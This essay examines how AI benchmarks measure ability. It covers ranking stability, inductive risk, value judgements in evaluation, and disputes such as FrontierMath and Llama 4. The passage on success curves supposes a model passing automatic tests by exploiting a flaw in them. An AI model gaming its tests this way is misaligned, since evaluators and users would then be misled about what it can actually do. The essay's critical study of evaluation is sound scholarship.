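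Theories of human ability usually treat a person's unexpected mistakes as random, so that they roughly cancel out over many questions. Applying these theories to AI creates a further problem because models often make systematic mistakes that depend on a question's wording, and most benchmarks word each question only one way. Averaging over more questions by the same writers won't remove an error that comes from their style. Evaluators can reduce the error by testing several wordings, but they must then decide which wordings are natural enough to include.

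Kalaitzidis proposes a stricter check, in which an evaluator should first work out what mechanism a claimed ability requires, then ask whether a system without that mechanism could pass the test. If it could, the test can't show that a system has the ability. For example, someone might claim that a system learns on its own by correcting itself as its surroundings change. A test that records only how many attempts the system needs to finish a task can't distinguish such learning from a fixed strategy that works. The check is useful to a scientist who wants to know whether a machine learns, but a warehouse manager may reasonably not care, as long as the fixed strategy keeps working when someone rearranges the shelves.

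### Can rankings do without good measurement?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, and comments, "All of this is true." Yet researchers have relied on benchmarks for decades, and AI has improved enormously. Hardt argues that scores are unreliable but rankings are surprisingly stable, so benchmarks can guide research without measuring anything very well.

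*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested image-recognition models on new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The new sets followed the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy still fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. The loss on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress. A score of 90% therefore didn't mean that a model would recognize 90% of new pictures, even ones collected in the same way.

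Model rankings were much more stable. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) created a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as possible in other respects. When they trained the most important model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also strongly correlated between the two datasets.

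These results strongly support how researchers used benchmarks in that period. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) repeats Hardt's description of benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier one. That requires only a reliable ranking, but many of the claims people now base on scores require more. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, or an employer who wants to know whether it fails too often, learns little from its rank.

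Hardt also explains why the evidence from image recognition may not apply to language models. In the *ImageNot* experiment, every design learned from the same training data. Language models learn from huge, largely unknown collections of text, so a weaker model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks, which introduces the instability that Zhang and Hardt found. And as models surpass the people who grade them, evaluators increasingly use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-labelled answers would.

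To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt proposes training every model on the same material for a task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and needs no separate training data. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, differed considerably under direct testing but agreed much more closely after every model had prepared this way. Another pair of rankings that agreed from the start still agreed afterward. Rankings of language models can therefore be stable, but the usual way of testing doesn't guarantee it.

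Equal preparation also changes what the ranking measures. Hardt compares the models to students and asks whether someone would prefer the better student or the one who prepared more for the exam. A laboratory choosing a model to develop further should want the better student, but a small business that will use the model as it comes should probably want the better-prepared one, provided the preparation covers the work it needs done. Rankings with and without equal preparation could both be stable and accurate, yet put different models first.

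In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* described Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. Better methods can repair a good deal, though they can't determine which abilities are worth testing. For example, they can show that a test of "reasoning" mostly tests reading, and its designers can then change the questions or the name. Hardt recalls that companies competing on ImageNet worked hard to distinguish a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer. A ranking of their systems could replicate perfectly on every new set of photographs without showing that this ability matters.

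## Does measurement have to involve value judgements?

Defenders of the value-free ideal think moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. They want people with different values to be able to agree on every scientific result, just as someone who loves spaniels and someone who finds them dull can agree about which system is better at telling two breeds apart. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, states the ideal as a rule that scientists should "as much as possible, avoid significant non-epistemic value-judgments" when making genuinely scientific choices. "Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge, so the rule permits values such as accuracy, which help people find the truth.

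In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas attributes part of the appeal of value-free science to philosophers' desire to keep science above the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s. These philosophers separated how scientists arrive at a claim, which anything may influence, from how scientists justify it, which should depend only on reason and evidence.

The ideal therefore doesn't exclude values from every part of science. Douglas notes in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that people widely accept that values may guide which problems scientists study, which methods are too unethical to use and what society does with the results. METR can choose software tasks because it worries about dangerous AI without violating the ideal, so a critic who points out only that somebody chose the tasks hasn't refuted it. Even Rudner, who famously attacked the ideal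 in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), found arguments of that kind "utterly too frail". A successful critic has to find values in the reasoning that leads from evidence to conclusion.

### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner looked for them in the decision to accept a claim. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
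2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense of "bad".
4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner argues that we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that detonating the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

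Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first step. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Always using the doctor's standard doesn't help, because the monkeys would then go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and let the vet and the doctor decide.

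A developer can follow this advice by publishing a model's full success curve instead of a single time horizon. Each user can then find the longest task worth delegating, and the developer no longer has to decide whether "able" means succeeding 50% or 98% of the time.

Rudner foresaw this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% is still accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious to this view and conceded that the view's difficulties might be fatal. Similarly, a developer who publishes a curve is claiming that the curve is about right, and adding a margin of error makes a further claim about the margin. But a small mistake about the margin will rarely change anyone's decision, so this objection alone gives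 a developer little reason to worry.

Douglas's stronger answer is that scientists make risky decisions long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, and reported a different number of tumours each time: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote.

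A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will raise few false alarms but may make dioxin look safer than it is, and calling them all cancerous does the reverse. These decisions can affect regulation, which Maine relaxed after the 1990 review. An official who sees only the resulting estimate of risk can't correct for them. Douglas adds that because people act on what scientists tell them, scientists have the same duty as anyone else to consider the foreseeable harm from their mistakes.

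A success curve has doubtful cases too. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one-hour tasks. It clearly succeeds in 70 and clearly fails in 20. In the other ten it passes the automatic test, but perhaps only by exploiting a flaw in it. Its success rate is 80% if reviewers accept those ten attempts and 70% if they don't. A firm that needs a rate of 75% would use the model only if reviewers accepted them, and a published curve wouldn't show that the firm's choice depended on ten arguable decisions.

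Reviewers could judge the attempts without knowing which model made them. Douglas supports such blinding but points out that it works only if doubtful cases are spread evenly across the groups being compared. The pathologists could tell which rats had received higher doses because the livers showed signs of poisoning, and most of the doubtful growths were in those rats. If most of the doubtful passes come from the newest model, a lenient reviewer will favour that model even without knowing its name.

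A better remedy is to extend Jeffrey's advice to the data. The developer could publish one curve that counts the doubtful attempts as successes and another that counts them as failures. This works if reviewers recognize which cases are doubtful and the kinds of doubt are few enough to report. Douglas also accepts that weighing errors is pointless when there is almost no chance of being wrong, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the field. A test of addition with a carefully checked answer key comes close to the first exception.

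### Can careful wording remove the risk?

Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by stating their findings carefully and making the uncertainties explicit, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An evaluator who isn't sure that a model's time horizon is 12 hours might be almost certain that it is between 3 and 50 hours. If the claim is cautious enough, the evaluator has hardly any risk of error to weigh.

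This is a good defence of many scientific claims, and AI companies could use it far more often. But a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to help anyone, and someone has to decide how wide to make it. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers can't avoid value judgements in practice, without assuming that they must report in the form Rudner had in mind. For example, if a minister wants every risk labelled low, medium or high, an adviser whose estimate falls near a boundary has to choose whether to risk overstating or understating it.

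Anthropic faced a similar choice in August 2026, when its private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was just under its threshold of two. It said publicly that the speed-up was still below two, which sounded cautious but left out the uncertainty that mattered most to readers worried about the threshold.

### When a description is also praise

Even a perfectly certain result has to be described in words, and some words evaluate as well as describe. Philosophers call the ideas behind them thick concepts. To call someone open-minded is to say how they respond to new evidence and also to approve of it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, apply this to AI benchmarks, drawing on feminist philosophy of science, which examines how social values shape research. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

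1. "Intelligent" describes what someone or something can do, and also praises it.
2. To decide which tasks belong in a test of intelligence, a designer must therefore decide which abilities are worth praising.
3. So the claim that one model is more intelligent than another depends partly on a value judgement, even if every answer was marked correctly.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a statement a mixed claim if it reports an empirical relationship and the definition of at least one of the things it relates depends on a value judgement. "AI tools make programmers more productive" is an example. Researchers can test it with a randomised trial, but they first have to decide which output is valuable.

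A common way to try to avoid value judgements is to replace an everyday word, such as "intelligence", with a technical term. Intelligence researchers did this with Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. Researchers can calculate *g* without judging whether it is good. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only general performance. Researchers still disagree about how to group narrower abilities, such as working memory. Psychologists also defend IQ tests by pointing out that the scores predict health, education and careers, which matter because people value them.

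The reply also applies to Epoch's capability index. Its formula contains no judgement about what is good, but people chose the benchmarks that go into it, and readers care about the result only because they think it represents something worth having.

The comparison with IQ holds best for this choice of tasks. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties, and the UK later used such tests to sort children into more and less academic schools. These uses influenced what the tests treated as intelligence. AI benchmarks also reflect their designers' purposes. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, didn't test whether a model could detect toxic language. HELM, a later benchmark, did because its designers wanted to cover socially important uses.

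The comparison with IQ testing is weaker in other respects. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note that intelligence researchers, unlike benchmark designers, try to explain differences between people by heredity and environment. A child with a low IQ score can also end up at a worse school, which may lower the child's later scores and make the first one look accurate. A type of model that scores badly may similarly lose funding and fall further behind, but there is no obvious counterpart to the injustice done to the child. Because developers train models for many tests at once, a general factor in AI scores is weaker evidence of a shared ability than a general factor in human scores.

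The history of IQ testing is a good reason to ask who chose the tasks and why, but it doesn't show that a particular AI benchmark is unjust. Doctors can measure blood pressure even though health is a thick concept too. The argument also applies only to claims that use thick concepts. It applies to "System A understands tenants", which praises the system, but not to "System A matched the office's labels on 92 of 100 letters", which doesn't.

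### Accuracy, simplicity and scope

Critics have also questioned whether epistemic values are as innocent as the ideal assumes. Their argument has four steps:

1. The evidence often fits more than one theory.
2. Scientists then choose between the theories by looking for qualities such as simplicity.
3. These qualities can conflict, and the evidence doesn't say which matters most.
4. So moral and political values may influence the choice.

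The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five such qualities: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new discoveries). Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science, proposed a different list. Longino kept accuracy, under the name "empirical adequacy", but preferred novelty to consistency with existing theories. Longino also preferred theories that recognise differences and complicated interactions over simple, broadly unifying ones, and valued theories that serve human needs and spread power. Anyone who finds this list too political has to explain why preferring simple, unified theories is more closely connected to truth than Longino's preferences are.

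Researchers can sometimes settle a choice between measurement methods by testing which predicts better. For example, Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve predicted results on new tasks better than METR's simpler one, so researchers don't need to rely on their political values to choose between them.

A single index and a set of separate scores can both be accurate. Epoch's index has scope and simplicity, which are both on Kuhn's list. A reader with Longino's priorities would rather see where each model does better or worse than the index predicts. The index suits a reader who wants the general trend, and separate scores suit one with unusual needs, such as an office with many tenants who write in other languages. A defender of the value-free ideal can fairly say that these readers are asking different questions, and the ideal has always allowed people to choose their questions according to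 their values.

That defence doesn't help when people must act before the evidence is strong enough to show which of two answers is right, as with Moss's conflicting forecasts from METR's data. The dioxin study had the same problem. With about 50 rats at each dose, it couldn't detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so it couldn't show whether very small doses were harmless. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. Simplicity is a poor reason to prefer one assumption in such a case. It makes more sense to ask which mistake would be worse, which is again the problem of inductive risk.

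### What does "given this definition" secure?

Defenders of value-free measurement can accept much of this and still rely on conditional claims. If passing METR's tests counts as finishing a task, and METR's human times are right, then Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Even someone who thinks passing those tests is worthless can accept that claim. On the other side of the debate, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept something similar. They think ethical values should help decide which tasks and standards of validity to use, but that once those are settled, researchers should evaluate the research by epistemic values alone.

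A conditional claim can also cover many values at once. In the housing example, system B is better than system A for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. An analyst can prove this without deciding how bad a missed emergency is. The result is as factual as any arithmetic and more useful than a single score with a hidden weight.

The defence doesn't settle which definition to use. If intelligence is the ability to recite railway timetables, then a timetable database is highly intelligent. That conditional is true, but it doesn't make the database a good tutor. To judge whether a definition is good, people have to consider what they want the measure for. Some will also care about the measure's social consequences, which Messick wanted to make part of validity itself.

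A conditional finding doesn't justify a headline that leaves out the condition. "If these tests show ability, the model is able" implies "the model is able" only if the tests do show ability. Anyone who says simply that the model is able is therefore endorsing a definition of ability as well as reporting a result. A developer can't blame careless readers for dropping the condition when its own announcement puts the score in the headline and the conditions in a footnote.

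The conditional claim can also involve inductive risk, because someone still has to decide whether the ten doubtful attempts passed. This doesn't make the result a matter of opinion. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) argues in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* that freedom from values is at best a criterion of objectivity or a means to it. Evaluators have other means of achieving objectivity, such as letting outsiders repeat the scoring.

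### Which influences are illegitimate?

In *Values, Bias and Replicability*, Sikorski (2024) defends the value-free ideal, the view that values should not affect how scientists judge evidence. Sikorski argues that anyone who rejects this ideal must also accept some practices that have made published findings unreliable, such as favouring results that suit whoever paid for the research.

Douglas tries to prevent this by distinguishing two roles for values. Values play a direct role when they are themselves the reason for a choice, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without consent. They play an indirect role when they help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. Douglas allows only the indirect role in judging evidence, so wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it.

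This rules out wishful thinking, but a company could still get the result it wants by weighing errors selectively. Suppose a developer has to score doubtful attempts on two tests.

| Test | Worse error for people who rely on it | Cautious way to count doubtful attempts | Way that favours the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, for buyers | Overestimating the model | As failures | As successes |
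| Hacking, for a safety regulator | Underestimating the model | As successes | As failures |

A developer that chose the last column both times would have given more weight to its own lost sales and delayed releases than to the harm to everyone else, yet it could still defend each decision by saying that it had weighed the consequences of error. So besides asking whether values played a direct or an indirect role, we should ask whose losses the evaluator counted and whether it chose the rule before seeing which result the rule would give.

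Someone with a stake in a result can still be right. The paper industry had an obvious interest in the 1990 review of the rat livers, but pathologists had adopted a new system for classifying liver growths since the earlier reviews, so a different count doesn't prove bias. The sponsor's interest is a reason to have someone else examine the slides.

### Can a benchmark measure ethics?

The conditional defence is hardest to sustain when the answer key itself consists of moral judgements. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. A developer could turn the answers into a benchmark by scoring a car on how often its choices match the average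 response.

Such a score would measure agreement with the people who played the game, which doesn't show that the car ought to act on their preferences. LaCroix and Luccioni also object to using moral dilemmas as test questions at all. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Some utilitarians would sacrifice one person in both cases, while followers of Kant would refuse to push anyone. Philosophers use these cases to bring out such conflicts, so marking one choice as correct misses their purpose.

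A deeper problem is that an ethics benchmark needs moral facts to check answers against. Moral realists believe such facts exist, but some philosophers think moral statements only express attitudes, and others think they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a vision system can learn to recognize unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that pictures of unicorns do exist, and the labels are correct or incorrect about the pictures. A survey of moral opinions likewise supplies facts about opinions, which aren't what an ethics benchmark is meant to measure.

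This argument shows that designers can't assume moral realism, but not that realism is false, so it doesn't prove that an ethics benchmark is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni add that no dataset can cover every rare situation a system might meet, which they think would make such a benchmark impossible even if moral facts exist. But a driving test doesn't cover every situation either, and we still learn something about a driver from it. Their most convincing point is that a company claims much more than the data support when it advertises a high score as proof that its car is ethical. Customers may trust the car with their lives because of that claim.

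An earlier draft, *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022), also suggests a better way to report such results, using claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". Such a claim is conditional on the values it specifies. The Christian benchmark FAI-C-ST comes close to this form because it specifies the outlook used to judge a model's advice. A church school could use its scores to choose a tutor and a secular school could ignore them, without either disputing what the benchmark measured.

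## Whose priorities do benchmarks carry, and what do they do to research?

FAI-C-ST openly judges models by a Christian outlook. Most benchmarks include no statement of their outlook, so finding out whose priorities shaped one means looking at who wrote it, what questions it contains and who gains from a high score. Historians and sociologists have long studied official statistics this way, and three of their ideas help explain why AI researchers came to rely on benchmarks.

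### Numbers in place of trust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that people adopt strict numerical rules when they don't trust one another's judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed detailed rules for calculating the costs and benefits of its dams largely because it had powerful opponents.

The history of AI funding in the US fits Porter's argument. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts how DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars in the 1960s with few conditions. The results disappointed, and funding collapsed in the 1970s. It recovered in 1986 after a DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, introduced the Common Task Framework, in which every team worked on the same task and a separate government institute scored them. Funders no longer had to take an engineer's word that a project was going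 well. Some researchers resented the loss of freedom and compared it to "being in first grade again". But laboratories were soon testing their systems every hour, and some took part without DARPA money.

The second idea comes from *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens examined how people turn different qualities into amounts of one thing, such as money or points. This makes comparison possible, but some people object to the comparison itself. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the land of a Yavapai community. Officials wanted to weigh the land against the project's other costs and benefits, while many Yavapai said that no price could represent it. A parent choosing an AI tutor might similarly feel that no number of correct sums makes up for one piece of dangerous advice. Changing the weights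 in an average wouldn't satisfy this parent, who objects to combining the two in one score at all.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied what happens after institutions adopt a set of categories. *Sorting Things Out* (1999) describes how, in apartheid South Africa, the racial category officials assigned to people determined where they could live and whom they could marry. In a much milder case, nurses drew up a standard list of their tasks so that hospitals would recognize work that had gone unnoticed, but the list also made it easier for managers to monitor the nurses. Bowker and Star point out that a standard becomes difficult and expensive to change once many people depend on it.

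One of the first AI benchmarks became a standard almost by accident. Around 1960, two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage, but warned that the collection was incomplete and that a proper standard would need more thought. Other laboratories used it anyway. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy scored only 19.6% on Highleyman's characters, which shows why a shared test was useful. Orr and Kang observe that researchers later forgot his warning.

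### What do machine-learning papers praise?

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied researchers' priorities through the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in total, and listed every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. The list contained 59 values.

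| Value | Share of papers that praised it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Sixty-eight percent of the papers mentioned no societal need that the research might meet, and 4% rigorously explained how it would meet one. Only two papers mentioned possible harms. Among the papers that praised efficiency, which can itself be a political value, 15% praised using few resources. The others mostly praised doing more with the same resources.

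The ranking of the values is more reliable than the individual percentages. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a sentence expressed a given value, but most values are absent from most sentences, so even careless annotators would often agree. Corrected for chance, their agreement on the values in each paper was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on which values were most common was 0.80.

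Birhane and colleagues also found that the share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. For the largest technology companies, it rose from 13% to 47%. They conclude that the field defines its main values in ways that concentrate power. For example, papers treated very large datasets as normal, which favours whoever can afford to collect them. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the counts alone don't establish it. A rural clinic also wants accurate and efficient models, and companies may have hired researchers who already cared about performance.

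Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, did a similar analysis on a much larger scale. They labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, built a classifier from lists of telltale words and phrases, and ran it on 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. On sentences held back for testing, the classifier's scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across values, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

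Priorities varied by field. Papers on operating systems stressed efficiency and performance, while papers on computer vision stressed performance, generalization and novelty. Papers combining computing with another subject, such as biology, were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention efficiency or novelty. So the values that Birhane and colleagues found in machine learning aren't simply what all computing research requires. AI researchers mentioned seven of the ten values more often over time between 2013 and 2022. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that researchers had begun to express their values more clearly, but researchers may just have learned to advertise their work better.

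The two teams disagree about automatic labelling. Birhane and colleagues had tried it and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed subtler ones. Jiang and colleagues also applied their classifier only to abstracts, which have little room to discuss harms, so it is more useful for comparing fields than for showing that a field neglects something.

A more basic objection is that what researchers write may not show what guided them. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that authors write conference papers to win over reviewers, so the papers reflect what authors believe the community values. Baxter and Germani show that a technical choice may also reveal little about motives. One researcher might choose a small, fast model to reduce carbon emissions and another because the laboratory has only one old computer. Either might adopt a fashionable model to help get a paper published.

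This objection works against claims about what individual researchers care about, but it is weaker against claims about what the field rewards. If an author cares about justice but leaves it out of a paper to please reviewers, that is evidence that reviewers don't reward it. Conferences can also change what authors write. NeurIPS began asking for broader impact statements in 2020, after the latest papers in the sample, so the finding about harms describes earlier habits.

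### Who writes the questions?

The contents of benchmarks provide more direct evidence. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) analysed 20 question-answering datasets in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap*, which Kraft co-wrote, several had too many questions about men and Western places. Most of the datasets came from elite Western institutions and tested only English, and their documentation often included little about who had written or labelled the questions.

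The right mix of questions depends on what the test is for. A sample full of American places suits a test of what Americans type into a search engine, but not a test of knowledge about the world. The questions themselves are better evidence of bias than the institution that wrote them, because a rich university could produce a balanced test and a poor university could copy an unbalanced one.

An unbalanced benchmark can affect what developers build. Suppose 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions are about Europe and North America and ten are about everywhere else. A developer can afford new training data for only one group, and either purchase would let the model answer another tenth of that group's questions. The Western data would raise the score by nine points and the non-Western data by one. A developer who cares only about the score will buy the Western data even if it costs eight times as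 much. But a company that wants customers in Nairobi has another reason to buy the non-Western data, so the effect depends on how much the score matters compared with sales.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms of benchmarks into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial pressure and narrow coverage. One of the studies they cite found that researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that a handful of elite institutions had introduced the dominant ones. Another found that most medical benchmarks didn't meet the needs clinicians described, and that there were no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently.

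The review is a good guide to the criticisms but can't show how common the faults are. Eriksson and colleagues started from Raji and colleagues' critical paper and followed citations in both directions, keeping only works mainly about problems with benchmarks. A paper that found a benchmark worked well would probably have been left out. Even so, nearly 55% of the works were from 2023 or later, which suggests that concern grew quickly as language models became popular.

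### Did ImageNet change what counted as progress?

The strongest claim about benchmarks is that they change the direction of a whole field. Dotan and Milli (2020) argue this in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, using the case of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that underlie today's language models. In 2012 a deep learning system called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. No one had entered a deep learning system in the previous two years, but by 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

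Dotan and Milli question the usual explanation, that AlexNet proved deep learning was better, by asking what it was better at. Some methods do best with a few thousand examples and others with a million, so the size of a benchmark's dataset can determine which method wins. In 2010, ImageNet's contest used about 1.46 million pictures in 1,000 categories, while the better-established PASCAL contest had fewer than 20,000 pictures in 20 categories. Deep learning needs a great deal of data and computing power, and ImageNet rewarded accuracy regardless of how much of either a system used.

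Researchers then began to judge other work under the same conditions. The computing used for the most important AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. A researcher who cared about privacy might have preferred methods that need less personal data, and one who cared about emissions might have preferred methods that need less electricity. Dotan and Milli also worry about dependence on the few companies that can make or afford the necessary chips, and they think this dependence would continue even if the chips became cheap.

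Their argument is compatible with deep learning's success being real. AlexNet recognized more pictures than its rivals, and the matching rankings on Salaudeen and Hardt's ImageNot suggest that such results didn't depend on ImageNet's particular pictures. But ImageNot was just as large as ImageNet, so it can't show which methods would have won with little data.

Dotan and Milli's best evidence is that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with deep learning in the 16 months before AlexNet's victory, but those wins had much less influence. Deep learning's success therefore can't fully explain AlexNet's influence. Researchers may have come to believe in large datasets, as Dotan and Milli suggest, or they may reasonably have found a big win on a harder test more convincing.

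Settling such questions requires knowing what researchers would have done without the benchmark. A study could take similar topics, only some of which acquired a popular benchmark, and compare how research on them changed. A stronger test would be for a funder to choose at random which topics get a prize and a leaderboard, then track the methods and money each topic attracts. Dotan and Milli offer a conceptual argument with one main case. Orr and Kang recount the history of three cases, chosen to illustrate the growth of competition. Neither work can rule out that falling chip prices and the growth of the web would have made deep learning dominant anyway.

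There is much better evidence that benchmarks affect people's daily work. DARPA's teams tested their systems every hour, and OpenAI trained an experimental model to see whether it could raise its GDPval score. In the Netflix Prize, which began in 2006, the film-rental company offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. About 40,000 teams worked from 100 million ratings. The winners combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the result because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then Netflix was also streaming films and could see what people watched, so the predictions the teams had worked to improve mattered less to the company.

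### What money can buy

High scores can be worth a lot to a company. In *Constructing Capabilities*, Grill recalls that an error in a public demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard cut the company's market value by about $100 billion in a day. Grill sees a conflict of interest because the companies with the most to gain from good results also control much of the testing. Two disputes in 2025 showed what this control can involve.

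In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved under 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed verbally not to train on the ones it could see. Besiroglu said it was a mistake not to have been more open, particularly with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

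Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft go too far when they write in *The Benchmark Trap* that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because having access to the answers doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them. But outsiders couldn't check a verbal promise, and the mathematicians couldn't decide whether to work for OpenAI if they didn't know that they were doing so. The released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't prove cheating either, because the released model wasn't the one that OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

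The other dispute concerned Meta's Llama 4 models. When Meta released them in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two unlabelled answers. Meta's announcement said an "experimental chat version" had earned the rating, but the model people could download was different and ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to voters.

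Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. In an interview published in January 2026, Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both statements can be true, because a company can report the version that scores best on each test without having trained any version on the test questions.

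A rich company can also more easily test many versions and pick the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on LMArena before the release, although LMArena disputed some of the paper's other conclusions. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and random error typically moves each rating by ten points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A small laboratory that can test only one version doesn't get this advantage, even if LMArena treats every vote equally.

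### From disadvantage to injustice

Branford and Kraft argue that these problems together amount to structural injustice. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that a group can be oppressed without anyone intending it, if ordinary practices keep burdening that group to the benefit of others. Branford and Kraft find four of Young's five forms of oppression in benchmarking.

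Exploitation occurs when one group's work mainly benefits another. For example, university researchers may improve a method on a public benchmark that only a large company can afford to turn into a product. Marginalization shuts people out, as when researchers improve a model's Yoruba but the popular benchmarks test only English. Powerlessness means taking part without any say in the rules. Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's outlook is treated as universal, as when researchers present a test of mostly Western facts as a measure of knowledge of the world.

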